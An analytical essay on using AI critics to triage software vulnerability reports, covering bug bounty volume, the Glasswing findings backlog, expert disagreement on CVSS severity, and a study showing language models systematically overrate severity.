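HackerOne uses AI to sort the reports it handles for other companies. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), the company's own account, reports that submissions in the third quarter were 130% higher than a year earlier. AI agents now handle close to half of all reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplication or irrelevance, and a person reviews the decision if the researcher comments on it. By October, HackerOne was processing about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier, roughly in line with the growth in submissions. It had also hired more staff, so the increase in processing was not due to the agents alone.

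Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simple decisions but doesn't give an error rate for either. A mistaken closure would go unnoticed unless the researcher or the company objected. Anthropic, whose Claude models HackerOne uses, advertises a larger saving in *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude*, from 20 minutes per report to 5. At 5 minutes each, Microsoft's 2,400 fruitless submissions would take only 200 hours a month to check. But the 20-minute average probably includes many easy cases, while Microsoft's figure of an hour is for showing that a reported issue doesn't exist.

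### What different limits keep out

A cap on open reports is easy to enforce because nobody has to read them, but it blocks good reports as readily as bad ones. The Italian security company Bynario used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 potential flaws in Apple's macOS within three weeks. One, in the Screen Sharing feature, could give an attacker full control of a Mac, and Leong reports an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000. Apple's system blocked the report because Bynario had reached its limit.

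A cap on reports gives researchers a reason to rank their own findings and send the worst first. But they don't know what they will find next week, so they may send a minor flaw before they find a serious one. Apple would lose fewer serious reports if researchers could withdraw a minor one to make room.

Reputation rules let programmes give priority to people whose earlier reports were good. HackerOne uses a researcher's record when it routes reports. It now also requires proof of identity before anyone can submit to a paid programme, which makes it harder to start again under a new name. But a record reflects the reporter's past work rather than the flaw being reported, and a short record is a less reliable guide to a report's quality now that AI has made it easier for newcomers to find real vulnerabilities. Lee says HackerOne also looks for promising new researchers in its data, which may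 reduce the problem.

Programmes can also change the researcher's incentives by lowering the reward or asking for a deposit that they refund if the report is valid. With a reward R, a deposit d and a submission cost s, submitting is worthwhile when the chance of success is greater than (s + d) / (R + d). The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a report costs $1 with AI.

| Policy | Reward | Deposit | Lowest chance at which submitting pays |
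|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $1,000 | None | 0.1% |
| Reward cut to a tenth | $100 | None | 1% |
| Small deposit | $1,000 | $50 | 4.9% |
| Large deposit | $1,000 | $250 | 20% |

Cutting rewards strongly discourages careful work but does little to reduce mass submission. A researcher who spends $200 worth of time on a report would lose money on a $100 reward, even if certain to receive it. Google faces some of this risk with its Chrome browser. According to SecurityWeek, researchers say some rewards are now a tenth of what they were, although a complete attack can still earn $250,000.

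In this example, a deposit of about $250 would restore the old threshold of 20%. A deposit of that size would put off people with little money, including some with real findings. It would also make rejections more contentious, since programmes would profit from them. When curl rejects a report now, the usual reason is that the bug is real but doesn't count as a vulnerability. That is a matter of judgement, so a researcher could be right about the code and still lose the deposit.

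Requiring proof helps because it tests the report itself. It makes invented flaws much harder to submit and moves some of the checking to the researcher. But AI can now often produce a working demonstration from "a prompt or two", as Stenberg puts it, so proof no longer shows that the researcher put in much effort. A demonstration also shows that something goes wrong without showing that the problem is important.

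In November, Anthropic's scanner sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities with demonstrations. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the maintainers classified them.

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner's precision was 91% if any real bug counts as a true finding, but 11% if only vulnerabilities count. The second figure is lower than it would once have been because the project had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. The change proposed in the last row's finding would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

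### How the bottleneck moves to fixing

Faster checking sends more confirmed flaws to the developers who have to repair them. HackerOne (2026) found that organisations resolve critical flaws 61% faster than they did two years ago, yet the backlog of valid, unresolved findings grew by 131%. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had awarded more than $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software since 2012, stopped taking submissions. The programme explained that the balance between findings and the capacity to repair them had shifted, as quoted in Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*.

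curl's experience is more mixed. Stenberg's talk describes the fix as usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw, which would make assessment the main burden. But developers have more to do than write one patch. A release in October came with 24 published vulnerabilities, and curl's maintainers also repaired three older versions, which took 55 separate patches, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. Two weeks after Anthropic's batch arrived, they still had 11 of its bugs to address.

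The largest public record comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes a ledger of the results. Its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models produced a candidate | 37,966 |
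| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly from Anthropic, without an outside firm's review, and some of those may be false. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the pace. It responded with the scanner that curl joined, which is free to projects that ask for it, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that join can receive findings sooner, but they do more of the checking.

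The security company VulnCheck draws a harsher conclusion from the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 findings marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 have gone to maintainers but are not marked as fixed. By these figures, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the findings they received, or about 12% using Anthropic's count of 629 patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's count includes every patch maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the subject.

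The two counts differ even more over time. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes between early September and November. But when Garrity (2026) reviewed the dashboard for VulnCheck in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, it showed 421 patches. By that measure, maintainers released about 208 more in two months. Meanwhile, the number of reports in the ledger still awaiting a fix rose from 2,096 to 4,866, so reports are outpacing repairs on either count.

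Maintainers might still catch up despite these totals, because more than half of the waiting reports were added within the previous two months and any false ones need no repair. Still, there is direct evidence of strain. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, and that a serious bug took about two weeks to fix on average.

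### What to do with more findings than anyone can repair

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to a VulnCheck figure in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck credits 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. Two cases are too few for a firm comparison, and attackers have had little time to use the newer flaws.

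When developers can't repair every flaw in time, finding more flaws helps only if they are ranked well enough to change which ones get repaired. Suppose a critic finds 1,000 real flaws in a company's software, of which attackers would exploit 14, and the developers can repair 100 in time. If they choose at random, they will repair one or two of the 14 on average. If the critic then finds another 1,000 flaws, including 14 more that attackers would exploit, the developers will still repair only one or two of the 28 on average. If a ranking put the dangerous flaws in the first 100, they could repair all 14 in the first case and all 28 in the second.

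No critic can rank that well, because it can't predict exactly what attackers will do. The 1.4% also depends partly on which flaws developers repair. Attackers tend to choose convenient targets and may turn to others if developers repair those. Some flaws also escape attack because someone repaired them in time. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the other 98.6% as harmless.

A critic can more easily identify flaws that almost nobody will encounter. Stenberg describes AI models trying strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens. Many of these combinations would never occur in practice, or would fail so consistently that a programmer would notice at once. The critic could report such cases as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. The label matters because curl can't ignore even a minor vulnerability. If the project refuses to list a real one in the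 public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and someone else may list it, and users everywhere then have to respond.

Critics can also reduce the work each finding takes by including a good patch, which shortens the repair and can move the finding up a p × L / c ranking. Some of the patches in Anthropic's batch were almost exactly what curl needed, though most of the repairs took human effort. Shorter explanations would also help, and curl now asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting a long AI-written text.

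Merging repeated findings also reduces the work of checking reports. Anthropic marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in its ledger as duplicates, more than a fifth. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Many had already gone to maintainers before Anthropic noticed they were duplicates. VulnCheck instead took the duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic delayed.

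Holding findings back until developers have time is also risky, because someone else, possibly an attacker, may find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. But Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw when its disclosure period ends, so a report that arrives when nobody can act on it may also expose users. A reasonable compromise is to send serious findings immediately and keep the rest in a ranked list that developers can take more from when they are ready.

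Trivial findings can also lead developers to stop accepting reports. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* says curl joined Anthropic's scanner because the company had already found a high-severity flaw in the project. After the batch of 45, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial. If curl left, its maintainers would have less to check, but they might learn of the next serious flaw later.

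## How far human experts agree about severity

A critic can learn severity from human ratings only if those ratings are reasonably consistent. The experts who checked the severity labels in PRISM agreed only modestly with the judge model (a kappa of 0.347), but that doesn't show how much people agree with each other. Software security has the best evidence on this, because thousands of people rate flaws on the same CVSS scale.

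### How 196 professionals scored eight flaws

In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work. Respondents had an average of 6.5 years of experience with it, and half considered themselves advanced or expert users. The researchers split eight flaws into two groups of four, and each person scored one group using CVSS version 3.1 and short written descriptions of the flaws.

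Wunder and colleagues concentrated on three of the eight CVSS questions (Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope) because the answers to these depend less on how a particular system is set up. They deliberately chose common flaws that experienced users said caused arguments, so agreement on a typical flaw may be better than their results suggest.

They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random answers would produce:

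- Finn's coefficient = 1 − (variance of the actual ratings / variance of random ratings)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The coefficient is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the answers are as spread out as random answers would be. Wunder and colleagues call values up to 0.20 very poor, up to 0.40 poor, up to 0.60 fair, up to 0.80 moderate, and above 0.80 substantial.

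One of the eight flaws was in Google's Chrome browser. A malformed image inside a PDF makes Chrome write to the wrong part of its memory, which lets an attacker run programs on the victim's computer. About 70% of raters said the attack comes over the network, and 30% said it is local. Raters could defend the first answer because the file arrives from the internet, or the second because the attacker never connects to Chrome directly and the damage begins only when Chrome opens the file. FIRST's official answer is Network.

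The four possible answers were Physical (1), Local (2), Adjacent (3) and Network (4), so the two groups were two steps apart. The variance of their answers is 0.7 × 0.3 × 2², or 0.84. Random answers would have a variance of 1.25, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.84/1.25, or 0.33, which counts as poor.

| Flaw | Question | How raters answered | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, malicious PDF | Attack Vector | 70% Network, 30% Local | 0.33 |
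| Adobe Acrobat, malicious PDF | Attack Vector | 60% Local, 40% Network | 0.21 |
| Banking app, intercepted connection | Attack Vector | 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent | 0.75 |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | 76% Required | 0.25 |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | 58% Required | 0.02 |
| Five different flaws | Scope | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

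The banking app has a much higher coefficient than Chrome, although its raters were also divided, because Network and Adjacent are neighbouring answers.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. The reflected kind requires the victim to click a prepared link, while the stored kind is saved on a page and runs for anyone who visits it. FIRST counts visiting the page as user interaction, but about four in ten raters did not.

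Participants agreed least about Scope, which covers whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. They split about 60 to 40 on every flaw, even though the official answer was Changed for the two scripting flaws and Unchanged for the other three, so their answers depended little on the flaw. One participant compared asking ten people about Scope to getting "10 coin tosses".

Some of these disagreements have little effect. The Chrome flaw scores 8.8 with Network and 7.8 with Local, both High. But another flaw, which lets an administrator of a Cisco product send unauthorised commands to its database, scores 7.2 (High) if Scope is Unchanged and 9.1 (Critical) if it is Changed.

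Experience made no measurable difference to how many answers people got right. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but 30% of participants had never read them.

### The same raters nine months later

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two flaws they had scored before and also scored two that were new to them. Of the 59, 68% changed the severity level of at least one flaw they rescored.

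Across all the flaws, there were 118 repeated ratings. The level stayed the same in 67 cases, rose in 27 and fell in 24. Because rises and falls were nearly equal, the raters were probably wavering rather than moving towards a new view. The changes also seem to be spread across the raters rather than coming from a few erratic people. If everyone had the overall 43% chance of changing each rating, about 68% would change at least one of two, and about 68% did.

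This inconsistency limits how well any critic can score when measured against human ratings. Suppose a rater wavers between two levels for each flaw, choosing one 69% of the time and the other 31%. The rater would then repeat an earlier rating about 57% of the time, as the participants did. A critic that always gave the rater's more frequent answer would match only 69% of the ratings.

Most participants knew that CVSS scoring was inconsistent and still found CVSS useful. The 85% who called CVSS inconsistent are probably those who agreed that scores depend on who calculates them, since only about half agreed that there was too much inconsistency. Many users seem to accept some disagreement because CVSS gives them a common language.

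### How ratings compare with official scores

Holm and Afridi (2015), in *An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, had 384 people rate flaws with version 2 of the system. According to Wunder and colleagues, 38% of the ratings put the flaw at a different severity level from its reference score in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US catalogue that NIST runs.

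*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether training or experience helps more. The researchers gave 30 flaws to 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students who had studied security for several years, and 19 security professionals. None of the participants had used version 3 of CVSS before, and they had about three minutes per flaw. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the one given by FIRST, which maintains CVSS. They left out Scope because even the scale's designers disagreed about it.

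On some questions, between 30% and 60% of the answers were wrong. Most wrong answers were only one step away from the official answer, so the final scores were usually close to the official ones. Security training reduced the odds of an error on most questions. The professionals, who had a median of six years' experience, did better than the security students only on User Interaction. One untrained student got all seven answers wrong for a flaw in Windows fax software but reported being confident.

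These results are fairly encouraging for anyone training a critic. The professionals had no clear lead, which suggests that people can judge severity without years of practice. But matching FIRST's answers shows only that someone applies the rules as FIRST does, not that the score reflects the harm a flaw would cause.

Organisations, like individuals, disagree about severity. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the NVD's version 3.1 scores with those from 266 organisations that issue catalogue entries, many of them software vendors. The scores conflicted for 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 flaws that both sides had scored. For 73% of the organisations, the median entry differed from the NVD's on at least one of the eight answers.

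Two assessors can agree on most single answers and still often differ on complete assessments. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Siemens AG as of 07/15/2026* (2026) shows that Siemens's answers matched NIST's in 262 of 320 cases, or 82%. If mismatches were independent, only about one flaw in five would match on all eight answers in an assessment. Mismatches probably cluster on difficult flaws, so the actual share may be higher.

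A regression by Zhang and colleagues predicts that when a typical vendor and the NVD disagree about a flaw's severity, the vendor scores it slightly lower. The paper concludes that vendors tend to score flaws 1.2 points higher, which would be surprising because vendors have a reason to play down flaws in their own products. But the 1.2 is the difference between vendors and other kinds of organisation. To compare vendors with the NVD, it has to be added to the model's constant of about −1.5, which gives a slightly negative result.

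Organisations also seem to be inconsistent in their own answers. Microsoft's entries included 159 groups of flaws with the same description, type of weakness and product. Microsoft's answers differed within 75 of these groups, and the NVD's differed within 62. Some of these differences may be justified, because Microsoft uses template descriptions that can leave out what distinguishes two flaws.

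A model trained on one organisation's ratings may learn that organisation's habits. Zhang and colleagues tested a model that predicts CVSS answers from vulnerability descriptions. On entries scored by the security company Wordfence, its accuracy on the User Interaction question was about 40% below the originally reported level.

### Whether agreement has improved

Zhang and colleagues found signs of improvement after January 2025. The share of organisations whose median entry differed from the NVD's fell from 48% to 16%. Very short descriptions also became much rarer, so outside analysts had more information.

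However, this measure counts an entry as agreement when only the issuing organisation scored it, so the figure would also improve if NVD analysts rescored fewer entries. Future data will contain fewer second scores, because NIST no longer routinely rescores entries that already have the issuer's score.

CVSS 4.0 should help in principle, because it replaces Scope and splits Attack Complexity into two questions. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the FIRST group still held several meetings after the release to clarify what counts as User Interaction.

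There is little direct evidence on whether people agree more when they use CVSS version 4.0. Wunder's laboratory began the *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024) to find out.

Comparing all published scores from the two versions doesn't settle the question. VulnCheck found that one organisation, VulDB, supplied 49% of the entries with a version 4.0 score. VulDB consistently records no damage to other systems, which lowers its scores. Without its entries, the spread of severity levels in version 4.0 looks much like that in version 3.

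### How translators grade errors

Many translation researchers compare translation programs using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which professional translators highlight each error and label its type and severity. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) defines a minor error as wording that could be better or more natural, and a major error as one that seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read.

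*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) gives each label a fixed weight. A minor error adds 1 point and a major error adds 5. A minor punctuation error adds only 0.1, and a passage too garbled to pick out individual errors adds 25. A sentence with two minor errors and one major error therefore scores 7, where lower is better. If a second translator calls the major error minor, the score drops to 3.

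Many versions of MQM also have a "critical" level. *Experts, Errors, and Context* dropped it because the line between major and critical was likely to be highly subjective. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) kept it, with weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors. With fixed weights, whoever sets them decides how many clumsy phrases are as bad as one reversed meaning, so translators don't have to.

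AI critics already use this scheme. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* describes models fine-tuned on scores calculated from human labels. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) describes AutoMQM, which has a language model mark the errors itself and then applies the same kind of weights as for human translators.

Translators' agreement looks low or moderate depending on how researchers calculate it. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) calculated kappas of 0.21 and 0.23 for two sets of English–German translations that professionals had marked. Its own annotators, who worked in two rounds, reached kappas between 0.26 and 0.54, depending on the languages. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) instead cites agreement of 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English.

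These figures also reflect more than agreement about severity, since two translators may agree that a sentence is badly wrong but highlight different words or choose different error types. MQM still produced better agreement than asking people to give each translation an overall score. As with the separate questions in CVSS and SSVC, people may find it easier to agree on specific problems than on a general impression.

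### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from ambiguous definitions. The Scope question is the clearest case, since raters split the same way whatever the flaw. Ambiguity can also make one person answer differently on different days, so raters who changed their answers after nine months weren't necessarily careless.

Raters may also lack information. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, comments about missing context were far more common for the questions about damage (67) than for Attack Vector (8), User Interaction (3) or Scope (9). NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 02/25/2026* (2026) shows how analysts fill such gaps. HackerOne rated one flaw's effects on confidentiality and integrity as Low, while NIST rated both as High because the entry listed "no limiting factors". Those two changes alone would raise the score from 6.3 (Medium) to 8.3 (High).

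Two different severity scores for the same flaw can both be right. Organisations told Zhang and colleagues that a company may score a flaw lower because its own version of the software has a protective feature switched on by default.

Raters can also agree on the facts but value them differently. One catalogue entry covered both a difficult attack and an easy one that could shut the system down. The organisation that issued the entry scored the scenario with the greatest impact, but other raters may combine features of both attacks. Raters may also disagree about a missing setting that makes it easier to steal login cookies but does no damage by itself. One participant in Wunder and colleagues' study admitted choosing an unsuitable answer to give a flaw the low score they thought it deserved.

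Whole rating systems differ in the same way. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four of them on 600 flaws and found kappas of about zero between CVSS and the others, which included SSVC and EPSS. The systems measure different things, so the low agreement doesn't mean anyone made a mistake.

Finally, people make careless mistakes, such as sending the catalogue an incorrect description. Some also misstate severity on purpose, which calls for different remedies.

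### What rules, comparisons and averages can fix

| Cause | Clearer rules | Comparing flaws in pairs | Averaging raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous definitions | Best remedy | Helps if people disagree about where a level begins | Helps if people misread the question in different ways |
| Missing context | Help if they require the missing facts | Little help | Little help if everybody lacks the same facts |
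| Differing values | Help if someone can decide whose values count | Little help | Gives a compromise that may suit nobody |
| Carelessness | Some help | Some help | Best remedy |

Clearer rules work only if people use them. *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) tested software that highlights relevant words in a flaw's description. Among 389 participants recruited online, the software did not consistently improve accuracy, though it helped with some questions, including Scope. Participants also did better on later tasks. Rules can also produce agreement without accuracy. If HackerOne and NIST both assumed the worst whenever a description left out a detail, their scores would match, but both would overrate many flaws.

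Comparing flaws in pairs removes the disagreement that arises when some raters are stricter than others. If a strict rater scores two flaws 8 and 6, and a lenient rater scores them 6 and 4, their scores differ by two points, but both rank the first flaw as more severe. FIRST's experts used comparisons like this to build version 4.0. The method takes more work than scoring. Fifty findings form 1,225 pairs, although an efficient sorting procedure needs to compare at most about 240 of them. Pairwise comparison also gives only an order, so the overseer still doesn't know whether the top finding is serious enough to act on.

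Raters can also discuss their differences. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three people independently rated the difficulty of each test question, then discussed any ratings at least two levels apart until they agreed. The researchers found that this reduced individual bias and inconsistency. Discussion lets people share facts the others lacked, but a confident person can talk the group into a mistake.

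Averaging doesn't require raters to discuss their ratings, but it reduces only errors that differ from one rater to the next. Suppose a flaw's true severity is 6.0, and four raters give it 4.5, 6.0, 8.5 and 9.0. Their average is 7.0, which is closer to the true severity than three of the four ratings. The remaining error of 1.0 could be due to chance or to a bias all four share, for example because nobody told them that the flaw affects only a test version.

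For a group of n raters, the typical error of the average is:

- Typical error = √(shared bias² + random error² / n)

The table assumes that each rater's random error is typically 2 points.

| Number of raters | Typical error with no shared bias | Typical error with a shared bias of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Going from one rater to four removes much of the error. After that, each extra rater helps less, and the bias they share remains however many there are. Asking one person four times would help less than asking four people, because that person's lasting biases would remain too.

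Majority votes have the same limit. About 70% of raters chose the official answer for the Chrome flaw, so a majority vote of 11 such raters would be right about 92% of the time. But only about 40% chose the official answer for Scope in the scripting flaws. A majority vote of 11 would then be right about 25% of the time, and a vote of 101 only about 2% of the time, so adding raters would make the wrong answer look more certain.

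Several organisations can share a mistake too. Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts to score a flaw in runC, a tool for running programs in isolated "containers", after the analysts had carried out an attack that exploits it. The analysts said that an attacker needs administrator rights inside the container. The NVD and two Linux companies had recorded that no privileges were needed, and a third company had recorded low privileges. If the analysts are right, carrying out the attack corrected an error that averaging the four published scores would not have.

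Averaging severity ratings is least useful when raters have different priorities. If hospital staff rate a flaw 9 because it could delay treatment, and hobbyists rate it 3 because they can restart the program, the average of 6 is wrong for both. A critic used by a hospital should learn from the ratings of people who know what the hospital needs to protect.

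## How accurately AI models judge severity

Experts disagree about severity, so no model can match all of their ratings. But models also make errors of their own, and in software security most of these errors overstate severity. The clearest evidence comes from bug bounty reports, where a model must rate a flaw from a long account by the person who found it.

### Eight models on 240 bug bounty reports

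Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. On Huntr, the reporter and the software's vendor agree on a full CVSS vector, which the site publishes with the report. Feng and colleagues treated this vector as the right answer. The models, all old by late 2026, ranged from ones small enough for a vendor to run on its own machines, such as Mistral-7B, to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

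The simplest of the four sets of instructions asked only for a score. The other three added steps to work through, a worked example, or both. DeepSeek-R1 got only two of the four sets because it already reasons in steps, so there were 30 set-ups in total. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the four smallest models on about 4,000 other reports.

| Method | Reports placed at the right severity level |
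|---|---|
| Always answering Medium | 39.17% |
| A conventional classifier based on word counts | 42.92% |
| Best model with instructions alone | 49.58% |
| Best model after fine-tuning | 56.25% |

With only 240 reports, each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the best model's lead over the word-count classifier is barely larger than the uncertainty. The fine-tuned figure is an upper bound because Feng and colleagues chose the training settings by checking results on the same 240 reports. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels, since professionals often change their own ratings.

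Without fine-tuning, every set-up gave at least 45% of the reports too high a score, and the worst did so for 91%. These figures count even the smallest excess. One set-up's errors were more balanced, as it scored 48% of the reports too low. But all the models failed on the benchmark's 25 Low reports. When the instructions included a worked example without the steps, no model recognised more than one of them.

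A model that avoids both ends of the severity scale would also overrate minor flaws. Qwen2.5-7B seems to have avoided both ends, as it rated only 2 reports Critical when 43 were. But GPT-3.5-turbo rated 46 reports Critical, about the right number, and still missed almost all the Low ones.

A few errors were only arithmetic. For one CVSS vector that scores 10.0, both DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA-3.1-405B gave 9.8. Developers can prevent these errors by having the model answer the eight CVSS questions and an ordinary program calculate the score.

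### Three confusions

Feng and colleagues read the models' reasoning on four of the reports to find out why the models erred. They found three confusions, all of which raised the score.

The models rated possible harm as if the report had demonstrated it. One report describes a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files. The reporter adds that an attacker could, for instance, plant a login key or a program for controlling the server. The agreed vector rates Confidentiality as None because the flaw itself discloses no data, but every model that gave a usable rating chose High. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files would let the attacker run programs, which could then expose data. That could well happen, but Feng and colleagues argue that CVSS rates only harm that a report substantiates.

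The models also took great harm as a sign that an attack had crossed an authorization boundary, which is what Scope measures. FIRST's specification gives the example of a Microsoft Word flaw that lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. The damage is severe, but Scope is Unchanged because Word and the files it can reach fall under the same authority. All eight models answered Changed. A newer model answered correctly, though it may have memorized the example from the specification. Human raters also do badly on Scope.

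Finally, the models treated missing information as the worst case. For example, a report on a software library may omit which programs call the faulty function. The attack is Local if only programs on the same computer call it, and Network if a public website passes its visitors' input to it. The models often remarked that a report was incomplete and then rated the flaw higher, which GPT-4o described as being conservative.

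This third habit is less clearly a mistake. Feng and colleagues say that CVSS treats missing information as unknown, but they also cite the user guide in which FIRST tells analysts to assume a "reasonable worst case" for library code. NIST's analysts have filled gaps in the same way. A model that assumes the worst may therefore be doing what many experts do.

Four reports are enough to show that these confusions occur, but not how often. Feng and colleagues haven't counted them across the other 236.

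### Why low ratings are hard to justify

One believable route to serious harm is enough to justify a high severity rating, but a low rating requires ruling out every such route, and a report rarely contains enough evidence to do that.

A model has enough evidence to rate the file-access function's flaw High if strangers choose the paths and a folder of medical records sits next to the safe directory. Rating it Low takes more evidence, because the model has to rule out every folder with a similar name that holds anything valuable and every way of placing a link that leads elsewhere. Suppose there are five such possibilities, each independent and 20% likely. The chance that none holds is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the flaw is probably serious even though each possibility is unlikely.

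Feng and colleagues' results for different types of flaw fit this explanation. Across all the set-ups, the median accuracy was 62.5% for access control flaws but only 28.6% for flaws that let people upload dangerous files. The severity of an upload flaw depends on what the server can do with the file, which reports seldom state in full. (Most types had fewer than 20 reports, so small differences between them mean little.)

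A critic that can inspect the software may be able to find the missing evidence itself. For example, program analysis can sometimes prove that an application never reaches a vulnerable function in a library it uses. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on the related task of deciding whether a vulnerability in a product's supply chain affects the product, and why. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict in 89.3% of cases and the right justification in 78.2%. Current agents can therefore often tell when a flaw does not matter to a particular product, although they sometimes seem to reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

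### Which errors spoil a ranking

An overseer who only needs to know what to check first can tolerate some errors better than others. The table shows invented scores for five flaws. The average error is 2 points in each of the last three columns.

| Flaw | True severity | All scores 2 points too high | Each score 2 points too high or too low | Only the two lowest scores too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
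| A | 7.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 6.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| D | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| E | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Resulting order | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E | A, C, B, E, D | D, A, E, B, C |

Uniform inflation doesn't change the order of the flaws, but it can cause problems for rules based on the scores themselves. A team that repairs everything above 7.0 tonight would now repair B as well as A. The team can correct for this by subtracting 2 from every score.

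In this example, random errors swap some neighbouring flaws in the ranking, but an overseer with time for three checks would still check A, B and C. Random errors can distort the ranking more than this when flaws are close in severity, but averaging several ratings reduces these errors.

Inflating only the low scores does the most damage. The overseer now uses its three checks on D, A and E, which puts the two least serious flaws ahead of B and C. Averaging ratings doesn't help if they all contain the same error. Subtracting a fixed amount doesn't work either, because the overseer can't tell D's inflated 8.0 from an 8.0 that a flaw deserves.

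The models in Feng and colleagues' study came closest to this last pattern. Each rated at most 10 reports Low when given a worked example, although 25 belonged there, and seven of the eight put too many in High. Depending on the set-up, between 5% and 42% of ratings were off by two or more levels. A single figure for accuracy or average error would not distinguish these ratings from uniformly inflated ones, so anyone testing a critic should also check how it rates minor flaws.

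### A report that separates claims from evidence

Feng and colleagues also tried changing the reports instead of the models. They had a model rewrite four reports under fixed headings. One heading covers what the attacker gains, and another covers the effect the reporter's demonstration produced. The reporter's claims about further consequences go under a separate heading, which the scoring model does not rate. The last headings cover facts the report leaves open and a summary of the evidence without attack code.

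Two newer models then scored the original and restructured versions. In one report, a website let users change an account's email address without entering the password. Claude Opus 5.5 inferred from the original that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account, and it scored the flaw 6.1. The reporter had never claimed that a takeover was possible. The model scored the restructured version 4.2.

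Whether 4.2 is better depends on which published rating is right. The flaw is rated 3.5 in the US catalogue, which is closer to 4.2, but 8.1 under the vector agreed on Huntr, which is closer to 6.1. The takeover is also a reasonable concern, even if the reporter didn't mention it. For another report, the model's score fell from 9.8 to 7.8, further from both published scores, 9.4 and 9.8.

The result also depended on wording. An earlier rewrite of the email report lowered the score to 2.4 by stating explicitly that the reporter had not claimed a takeover. The new format can make a model too cautious. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave the file-overwriting flaw only 4.0 because the demonstration had created a file without overwriting one.

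Allowing the models to answer "undetermined" may have been the most useful change. Both models gave that answer for Attack Vector and Privileges Required on all three library reports, with or without the new headings. Feng and colleagues suggest that a triage tool show the possible ratings in such cases. They would also have a person review any High or Critical rating that depends on a chain of further attacks, a change of Scope or missing information.

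### Short descriptions and ordinary bug reports

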